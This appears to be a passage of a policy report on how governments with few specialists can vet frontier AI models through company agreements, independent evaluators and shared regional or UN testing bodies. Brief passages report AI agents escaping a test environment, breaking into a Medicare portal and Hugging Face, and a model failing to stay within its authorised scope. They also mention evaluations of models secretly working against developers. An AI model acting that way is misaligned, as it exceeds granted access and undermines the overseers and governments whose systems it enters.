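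Apollo, for instance, will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The restriction on using staff conversations protects the company from gossip, but it makes it harder for an employee to alert the public through an evaluator, which is one reason to look at whistleblower protections separately.

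### Whether the evaluators are independent enough

METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access and free use of their models. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, extends the criticism to the field. He notes that many members of the AI Evaluator Forum grew with funding from effective altruism, a movement of donors and researchers that has put a lot of money into preventing AI catastrophes. Some people have also held roles at more than one organization in the field. A METR board member was a founding adviser at Transluce, and the head of another group, Guidelight, was formerly a policy adviser at OpenAI.

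These ties don't show that any finding is wrong. Most people who understand frontier models have worked at or closely with a developer, so a rule against all such ties would exclude many of the best evaluators. The overlap matters more when a ministry counts how many evaluators approve a model. If METR and Transluce both approve it, their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two groups with different funders, staff and assumptions. Shared donors might also steer both groups towards studying catastrophic risks and away from the ordinary failures that a clinic would notice first.

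Others worry that the team is too small. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and will spend most of their time keeping up with documents. In the same article, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security calls the arrangement the oversight that people have been asking for. Krell also prefers it to nothing, but advises treating the results as those of a pilot. That advice is sensible for a ministry too, because a clean report from such a team means it found no serious problem in the parts it examined.

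### What companies did under pressure

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause when it had no significant lead over a competitor. This counts against Anthropic if companies are judged by whether they keep their commitments, since competitive pressure was what made the promise valuable. A government that had bought Claude partly because of the pledge had no way to enforce it.

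Anthropic made the change in a public policy, so outsiders could see what they had lost. It also produced the risk report that METR then criticised. The company became less committed to a particular action and somewhat easier to check. If a dangerous model ever appeared, the weaker commitment would matter more to a foreign ministry than the easier checking, because documenting a risk does not stop a company from releasing the model.

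**The Medicare breach.** In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI was slow to tell the Australian government. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in September, according to Koh. OpenAI had already disclosed in July that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the software repository Hugging Face. A company that discloses one serious incident quickly may therefore be slow to disclose another.

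The case also shows a gap in purchasing contracts. A contract can require a supplier to report failures of its product, but an AI agent can break into the systems of a government that has never bought anything from the agent's developer. Australia needed a promise that covered any incident affecting its systems, whoever the customer was. An MoU with OpenAI identical to the one Australia signed with Anthropic would not have helped, because that text has no clause on incidents.

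In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. Giving up a major release costs money, so the decision is fairly good evidence that safety staff or executives could stop a product. But outsiders learned of it from the press and had little information for judging how bad the results were or what would have to improve before OpenAI released the model.

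OpenAI would thus score badly on incident disclosure and rather well on restraint, based on events that became public in the same month. Averaging the two scores would hide this difference, which a ministry needs to know about. If the ministry worries most about an agent loose in its network, OpenAI's slow warning matters more than its restraint.

### Independent ratings

Ratings of AI companies average many measures into one grade. The best known is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI. The institute asks outside experts to grade developers. The December 2025 edition graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a questionnaire. No company got an overall grade above C+.

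An index saves a small team a lot of reading, and the evidence behind each indicator may be more useful than the grade. However, the institute that chooses the indicators also campaigns on the subject. Companies that publish many policies can look better than companies that follow good ones without publicizing them. A panel of experts can agree on a grade and still be wrong about what happens inside a company. The December edition also predates the end of Anthropic's pause pledge, the Medicare breach and the new evaluators, so a ministry using it in late 2026 would have to update the relevant areas itself.

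A ministry could use the grades to decide which companies to question further. It should be reluctant to exclude a supplier over a small difference, because the gap between a C+ and a C may reflect one expert's view of one policy.

### The case for working with companies

The main argument for a low-capacity country to partner with AI companies is that the companies hold the models, employ many of the people who know how to test them, and are often the first to learn about a new danger. The Business Times reports that Anthropic has worked with Singaporean institutions since 2023 on tests that included red-teaming in English, Mandarin, Malay and Tamil. A government could have run some of those tests without the company, but it would have known less about why a model failed and been less likely to get the fault fixed.

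Early warnings are even more useful. IMDA told The Straits Times that earlier access lets trusted partners strengthen their defences before attackers can use a model, which is why South Korea wanted to hear about vulnerabilities in advance. An agreement also gives officials a named person to call, which may matter more in an emergency than any of its clauses.

The offers can also be cheap or free. Rwanda's teachers and developers get tools that the government might not otherwise buy. A health ministry that waited for perfect independence could deny patients something useful.

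### The case against

Under the Singapore agreement, Anthropic plans to provide technical and policy expertise while the government develops its AI rules, The Tribune reports. Regulators everywhere consult industry, and the company knows things that officials don't. But companies also want to sell their products, and a ministry with two specialists may have nobody who can spot advice that favours the company giving it.

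Contacts of this kind can start long before an MoU exists. Emails released by Australia's industry department (DISR, 2026) show that an official wrote to Anthropic under embargo about the National AI Plan just before its release, a couple of weeks after a conversation about the MoU. The email shows officials dealing with the same company both as a policy partner and as a business they may have to regulate. It isn't evidence of anything improper, since governments often brief interested parties in advance.

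Singapore has a more direct financial interest. Koh reports that the country's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, first invested in Anthropic in September 2025 and led a US$30 billion funding round in February 2026. According to Macquarie, another partner in the project, GIC is also working with Anthropic on data centres. The state gains when Anthropic does well, and it runs an institute that tests the company's models. There is no sign that GIC has influenced the institute, but a neighbouring country that relies on a Singaporean report about Claude should know about the investment.

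Governments can come to depend on a company's AI system through ordinary use. More than 1,500 staff at Singapore's government technology agency use Claude Code to build and maintain public services. If the agency found a serious fault in it, it would have to weigh the risk of continuing to use it against the cost of retraining staff and rebuilding their tools. Credits and free licences can create the same problem in a poorer country that has no budget to replace them when they run out.

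Using a product heavily also doesn't seem to give a country much influence. Singapore ranks second among 121 countries in its use of Claude relative to population, its sovereign fund is a major investor, and it has one of the world's more capable safety institutes, but it still gets no early access. Rwanda is unlikely to get better terms just by asking. The company signed an MoU with Korea while US export controls kept its top models from foreigners, so even a willing partner may be unable to provide access.

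The case against partnership is strongest when an agreement replaces vetting. After Australia signed its MoU, a critic told AAP, the Australian news agency, that safe Anthropic models would not be enough when people also use models from Google, OpenAI and others. He wanted Australia to put real funding into its own work on AI rather than rely on a document that is not legally binding. But a low-capacity country that refused all contact would lose training and warnings it can't get elsewhere. It would do better to accept the help but not rely on the company to judge whether its own systems are safe.

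### Reducing the risks

A government can sign with several companies, as Singapore has done. Each company then knows that it can lose business, and one company's silence about a fault matters less if a competitor reports it. But different companies may sell products that run on the same model. If a country contracted with Anthropic and also with Microsoft for a service that runs on Claude, it would still depend on one underlying model. A real alternative is a product built on a different model that has already passed the same local tests.

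Publishing an agreement costs almost nothing. Because Australia released its MoU, a journalist or opposition politician can compare the text with the company's announcement and ask why the promised findings are missing. The text should also list any credits, investments and free licences, with their value and expiry dates. If a company insists on keeping the whole agreement secret, officials should ask which clauses it doesn't want the public to see.

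Independent confirmation matters most for claims that would lead to a purchase. A ministry could accept a company's test of its own model as a starting point, then look for a report by an evaluator funded by someone else. It could ask whether the evaluator was free to publish, what the company removed and whether the removals affected the conclusions. To check whether the results hold in the country, a university there could repeat 50 of the company's test cases with native speakers. If its grades differed sharply from the company's, the ministry would know to run a full test.

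Separating purchasing from vetting is harder with five people. The official who negotiates for licences and credits will want the deal to succeed, so a different person should sign the test report and have the right to publish it. If the ministry is too small for that, it could ask the national audit office or another ministry to sign. Australia's clause denying Anthropic any preference in purchasing or regulation is worth copying, though it works only if the officials who make purchasing and regulatory decisions do not themselves benefit from the partnership.

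A low-capacity country should also choose carefully what to ask for, since it probably won't get everything. Early access to a frontier model is of limited use to a government that has nobody to elicit its dangerous abilities. Three requests would help more and cost the company little:

- notice within a fixed number of days of any incident that affects the country's systems, whether or not the government is a customer
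- the company's own test results in the country's languages, with the prompts and the grading rules
- places for the country's evaluators on training courses like the one in Singapore, and permission to spend credits on testing.

The first request deserves the most effort, because the other two have substitutes. A country can write its own prompts and send staff to a university course, but a company may be the only one that knows its agent has entered a government database without leaving obvious traces.

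## Shared testing bodies for regions and for the world

A low-capacity country gets little from an AI company when it negotiates alone, and it must pay the full cost of any testing it does alone. Sharing a testing body with other countries could help with both problems. Governments, researchers and the United Nations (UN) have proposed several such bodies since 2025. Most are still plans, and those that have started work have produced few results.

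### Why sharing saves money

Much of the work of vetting is the same for every country. Somebody has to find out what a frontier model can do with its safeguards off, maintain the testing software and negotiate with the developer for access. Call the yearly cost of this common work *F*. Each country also has local work, such as writing test cases in its own languages, which costs *L*. A country working alone pays *F* + *L*. If *N* countries split the common work equally, each pays

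*F*/*N* + *L*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the common work costs $5 million and the local work costs $0.3 million per country. If 20 countries split the common work equally, each pays $0.55 million instead of the $5.3 million it would pay alone.

| Countries sharing | Each country pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | $5.3 million |
| 5 | $1.3 million |
| 10 | $0.8 million |
| 20 | $0.55 million |
| 50 | $0.4 million |

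The first four partners save a country $4 million, while growth from 20 members to 50 saves it only $150,000. Each country pays at least $300,000, however many join.

Neighbours can share some of the local work too. Suppose $200,000 of each country's local budget pays for test cases in a language that four members have in common. If those four split the cost, each pays $400,000 in total: $250,000 for the common work, $50,000 for the shared test cases and $100,000 for other local work. Splitting the cost saves each of them as much as bringing in 30 more members would, which is a good argument for regional bodies.

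The comparison with $5.3 million makes the idea look slightly better than it is, because a poor country would never have spent that much. Its real choice is between paying $550,000 a year and doing no testing of this kind.

### Costs outside the formula

The work of coordinating grows quickly if every member deals with every other. A group of *N* countries contains *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs. If each pair costs *k* a year in meetings, translation and legal advice, each country pays an extra *k*(*N* − 1)/2. With *k* at $25,000, a member of a 20-country group pays about $790,000 in total, and a member of a 50-country group pays just over $1 million. The cost per member is lowest with √(2*F*/*k*) countries, which here is 20. A secretariat lowers the cost because each government deals with one office instead of 19 others, though the members have to pay for the office.

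They also have to agree on what to test. A health ministry worried about missed referrals may end up paying for tests of hacking ability. Even if only 40 percent of the shared work is useful to the ministry, it gets $2 million worth of useful work for $250,000, so it has reason to stay, but it will resent the arrangement if the largest contributors always choose the tests.

Some countries will use the results without contributing. If only 8 of the 20 contribute, those 8 pay $925,000 each and the other 12 pay $300,000 each. If one of the 8 leaves, the remaining 7 each pay about $1.01 million. Anyone can read a published report, so a finance minister may see little point in contributing, and the body closes if enough ministers decide not to.

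Members could reserve some benefits for those who pay, such as training places, confidential reports and a vote on the next year's tests. They could also set contributions by national income, since $250,000 is a much heavier burden for Malawi than for South Africa. Or a few rich governments could pay for most of the shared work, but they would then have most of the influence over it.

### The proposed African institute

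Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, propose a single safety institute for the continent. It would test AI models developed in Africa, research the risks AI poses there, and develop policy. It would also work with universities, set up local teams to work on problems such as political misinformation, advise regulators, and argue abroad for African priorities.

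Ministries mostly buy imported systems, so an institute that tested only African models would miss most of what they need to vet. The proposal partly addresses this by calling for the institute to secure enough computing power to evaluate frontier models as well. That would be a big step, since Africa hosts less than 1 percent of the world's supercomputers, according to figures that Segun and colleagues cite.

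Segun and colleagues separately recommend benchmarks in more than 25 African languages. These would support an early-warning system for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation, so a health ministry would still need its own clinical cases. They also want the African Union to hold a yearly forum on AI safety for at least ten years. Its 55 member states could negotiate there as a group with technology companies for fair terms and stronger safeguards. Rwanda would probably get more from a company that way than by negotiating alone.

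The paper appeals to companies and non-profits for money but does not estimate what the institute would cost. Few governments could contribute experts at first. A survey with data up to November 2023 found activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11 of the 41 African countries it assessed. Only Kenya had such activity in all three areas the survey covered: government frameworks, government actions and work outside government. Some countries will have started since then. The institute could build on the data protection acts that 36 African countries have.

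A smaller project already has funding. The Global Center on AI Governance, where several of the paper's contributors work, has a multi-year grant to establish an African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security with the University of Cape Town. The money comes from Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British foreign ministry. The hub can start without the agreement of 55 governments, but it could lose its funding if the donors withdrew.

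### The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI

Research groups from several continents launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI on 20 February 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. The founders include Digital Futures Lab in India, the responsible AI centre at IIT Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance and ITS Rio in Brazil. Urvashi Aneja, who founded Digital Futures Lab, said at the launch that many countries in the Global South are unlikely to have safety institutes of their own soon, and that civil society groups could fill some of the gap because they see how people use AI systems. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) describes the five projects she announced:

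- benchmarks for AI in many languages
- a classification of harms related to gender, for use in an incident database
- guidelines for government purchasing
- better evaluation methods, with a study of effects on jobs
- evaluations of whether generative AI tools help doctors and other health workers.

The health project comes closest to what the ministry with the clinic assistant needs. At the launch, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of why it matters. In some African languages, the expression for a pregnant woman's waters breaking literally means "thrown away water". An assistant that translates it word for word could miss an urgent case. Natasha Crampton of Microsoft said it would be hard to repeat such careful work across thousands of languages. Masakhane, a research community for African languages, works on about 50 of the continent's more than 2,000.

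According to Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026), by May 2026 the network had announced a Global South AI Safety Report, which it hopes to publish before the 2027 AI summit in Switzerland. It had also asked the UN to support independent evaluation, so that countries don't have to rely on what companies report about themselves. The newsletter lists no finished benchmark or test from the five projects, which is unsurprising three months after the launch.

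The members are research and civil society groups, so they can begin work without a treaty. But they have no legal power to obtain a model or a hospital's records, and no government has to act on their findings.

Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras warned at the launch that several AI safety networks were starting at the same time, in Africa, in China and through the UN, and asked them to coordinate. A country with two specialists can't send them to every meeting. If three networks each write a Kiswahili benchmark, they repeat much of the work that sharing was supposed to avoid.

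### The ASEAN AI Safety Network

Southeast Asian governments have gone further on paper. On 26 October 2025, in Kuala Lumpur, the members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations adopted a declaration establishing an AI safety network, ASEAN AI SAFE (ASEAN, 2025). Participation is voluntary, according to Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network*. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* reports that the leaders left ministers to work out how the network would operate and who would pay for it.

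The timetable then slipped. In December 2025 the US-ASEAN Business Council expected the network to have a headquarters in Malaysia early in 2026, with a secretariat and a governing council of senior officials. Bernama's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* (2026) reports that digital ministers endorsed the declaration in January and chose Kuala Lumpur for the secretariat. In May ASEAN's secretary-general said the network would be established "late this year" and could help test whether AI models comply with rules (ASEAN, 2026). By early December there was no public sign that it had opened.

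ASEAN has one advantage over Africa, which is that Singapore already has a safety institute with free software and experience running joint tests for nine governments. ASEAN members may still look elsewhere for help. In September, Vietnam proposed that China and ASEAN do joint research on AI safety and share methods of assessing risk, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam seeks to build safe AI future with China, ASEAN* (2026). In July, Vietnam had also signed an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which China proposed.

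| Body | Status in early December 2026 | Money | Published tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| African AI safety institute | Proposal | None | None |
| African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security | Grant awarded | Multi-year grant from Canadian and British public funders | None reported |
| Global South Network for Trustworthy AI | Working since February 2026 | No public budget | None reported by May 2026 |
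| ASEAN AI SAFE | Declared, but no reported opening | Left to ministers | None reported |

The safety institutes' Network has published more tests than all four combined, but it has only one member in Africa and one in Southeast Asia.

### What the UN bodies do

The UN has two new bodies for AI. Governments proposed them in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, and the General Assembly set them up in August 2025, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses what researchers know about AI. It released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and its first brief on a single theme on 21 September. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments and others that first took place in July 2026.

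Neither body tests AI systems. A ministry can use the Panel's reports much as it uses the *International AI Safety Report*. The Dialogue gives every country a chance to speak, including the great majority outside the safety institutes' Network. But in November, four months after the first Dialogue, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking governments to agree on common methods for evaluating and verifying risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

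The Indian summit also produced the Trusted AI Commons, a planned collection of testing tools, benchmarks and good practice that any country could use. It would lower the cost of the testing work that countries have in common, though somebody would have to check the contributions and keep them up to date. The collection would have the same limits as the free tools and public test sets that safety institutes already offer.

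Caribbean leaders have concentrated on computing power. Participants at an AI safety summit in Barbados in November proposed that governments, companies and philanthropies set up regional pools of graphics processors, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). These pools would help countries test large open-weight models, but not closed ones, which run on their developers' machines. They also would not pay for specialists' time.

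### The Finnish–Norwegian call

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway published a short statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The first signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included the presidents of Kenya and South Africa and the prime ministers of Australia, Canada and Singapore. Neither the United States nor China was among them. More than 30 countries had signed by mid-October, according to *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026).

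The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, by independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to develop common standards, report serious incidents to one another, and give every region access to scientific expertise and "trusted evaluation". They also ask UN members to build on existing arrangements and explore creating a new international institution that would set standards, make verification possible, and bring states together when a model's abilities pass an agreed threshold.

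The statement asks UN members only to "explore" an institution, though The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust* describes it as a call for binding international oversight. Its promise on evaluation doesn't specify what a government must provide or who would pay. A government could keep the promise by emailing British reports to Nairobi or by paying for a testing centre there.

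Other proposals followed quickly. Singapore's foreign minister suggested a UN framework convention on AI safety, a treaty in which states accept general duties first and negotiate the details later. At the Barbados summit, Guterres urged governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks. He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

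The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, wants every country to build a minimum safety infrastructure and offers Singapore's institute as a model. If every government copied the whole institute, each would pay separately for the same work, and most could not afford it. A cheaper minimum would be a few people who can read foreign reports, run local tests and stop a bad purchase.

The United States is likely to resist a strong global body. Its national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told the same Singapore conference in October that international institutions were too slow to be put in charge of cybersecurity. His objection would also apply to an AI testing agency, though he was not discussing one.

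### What an agency like the IAEA could verify

People who want a global institution often compare it with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. A state declares its material, and inspectors measure it, fit seals and cameras, take samples and compare their findings with the declaration. They have something definite to look for because a bomb requires kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, which few plants can produce.

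Advanced AI chips are the nearest equivalent. A few companies make them, and large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Inspectors could count the processors at a declared site, compare the number with sales records and work out the most computing the site could have done. For example, 10,000 processors, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40 percent of capacity, would complete about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model may pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

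Inspectors could also check that a company had released the model it tested. Software can compute a short fingerprint from a model's parameters, and changing even one parameter produces a different fingerprint. If the fingerprints of the tested and released models match, the parameters are the same. Inspectors would have to check the filters and instructions around the model separately. With enough access, they could confirm that the company had run the required tests, repeat a sample of them, and check who could copy the parameters.

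Shared testing bodies could not verify that a model is safe, since testers may have missed the method that brings out a dangerous ability. They also could not prove that no secret copy exists, because a thief can copy a model onto a few disks and leave the original in place. Once a company publishes a model's parameters, nobody can keep track of who uses them or for what.

Counting chips would also become less informative over time. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so a training run below the threshold might later produce the ability the threshold was meant to detect. A company could also divide training among several undeclared sites.

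AI inspections would be politically harder than nuclear ones. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five nuclear powers it recognises to accept full inspections, so the IAEA does most of its inspections in countries without nuclear weapons. An AI agency would have to inspect the countries with the most advanced models, above all the United States and China. The IAEA also can't punish anyone by itself. Its governing board can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

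The IAEA also trains scientists and lends equipment to poorer members. An AI agency could do similar work without the right to inspect, by training evaluators, paying for test sets and sending specialists when a ministry asks for help. A country with few resources would probably notice the benefits of this help sooner than those of chip inspections abroad.

### One body, many bodies or existing law

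Supporters of a central body, such as the World Internet Conference, which favours a UN-centred system, argue that AI risks cross borders faster than national rules can contain them. A single body would do the common work once and could negotiate with companies for all its members. A company would find it harder to refuse a hundred countries than to refuse Rwanda. But the US directive of June 2026 barred all foreign nationals from two models, and it would have excluded most of an international agency's staff. A central body would need the US government's agreement to test American models, as Britain did in the autumn. Its mistakes would also spread to every member, as the WHO's can.

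Komaitis supports the Finnish–Norwegian demand for testing but doubts that a new global institution is the way to provide it. He would rather connect many national and regional centres, as engineers did with the internet. No single organisation runs the whole internet. One develops its technical standards, another coordinates its names, and regional registries hand out its numerical addresses.

Internet security developed in a similar way. After a program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet in 1988, governments, universities and companies formed their own emergency teams. In 1990 they created a forum, FIRST, to share warnings. Komaitis wants AI evaluators to work like this, with common methods, accreditation for centres that can handle sensitive models, and agreed ways for those centres to access the models. An evaluator in Nairobi might notice a language problem that one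 in Silicon Valley would miss.

The comparison works well for local testing and incident warnings but is weaker on access, and Komaitis himself notes that AI is far more concentrated than the internet was. The emergency teams could examine the worm on their own computers, whereas an evaluation centre needs a company's permission to see an unreleased model. Accreditation might persuade companies to trust more evaluators but would not oblige them to. A distributed network would also duplicate some of the common work, although a ministry can be more confident in a result that two teams reach separately.

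AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, urges governments to enforce the laws they already have. A treaty would come too late for a patient whom an AI system harms next month, but rules on medical devices, privacy and consumer protection may already apply. This argument is strong in the EU, which has an AI law and regulators to enforce it, but weaker in a country that has no power to demand tests or whose regulator could not prove that a product had broken the law. Enforcing a privacy act in Zambia would also do little about a model in California that can plan a network intrusion.

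Governments can choose different designs for different tasks. Counting chips requires a treaty that gives inspectors a right of entry, but neighbouring countries could start writing Kiswahili test cases within a month. Only a national authority can order a clinic to stop using a product, so even a well-funded global agency would depend on local law to have much effect.

### Seats and skills

A country can join all of these bodies and still be unable to test AI systems. In *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, Cai and Guan (2026) argue that adding developing countries to a list of signatories is easy. They say a country is properly included when it can evaluate models, regulate what its government buys, build its own datasets and get computing power. They want a multilateral fund to pay for these abilities. They also want regions to accept one another's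 testing tools and regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new products).

Kenya belongs to the safety institutes' Network, has graded two rounds of joint tests and has signed the Finnish–Norwegian call. By Orembo's account, it still lacks the technical capacity to evaluate the frontier systems it imports. Signing another statement would not give it that capacity, but three trained evaluators and a budget for model fees might.

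Cai and Guan also doubt that the Global South will act as one bloc, because its members differ too much in what they can do and what they want. India and Brazil want more control over their own technology and rules, while small island states in the Pacific and the Caribbean depend heavily on regional organisations. Cai and Guan expect looser cooperation on particular problems, such as the need for cheaper computing and for data in local languages. If they are right, eight countries that share a language and a health problem may produce a useful test long before a body of 55 countries agrees on a budget.

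Seats on a shared testing body still matter because the members who hold them decide how to spend its money. If a country has skilled evaluators but no vote, the body may spend the year on hacking tests while that country's nurses wait for someone to check the translations.
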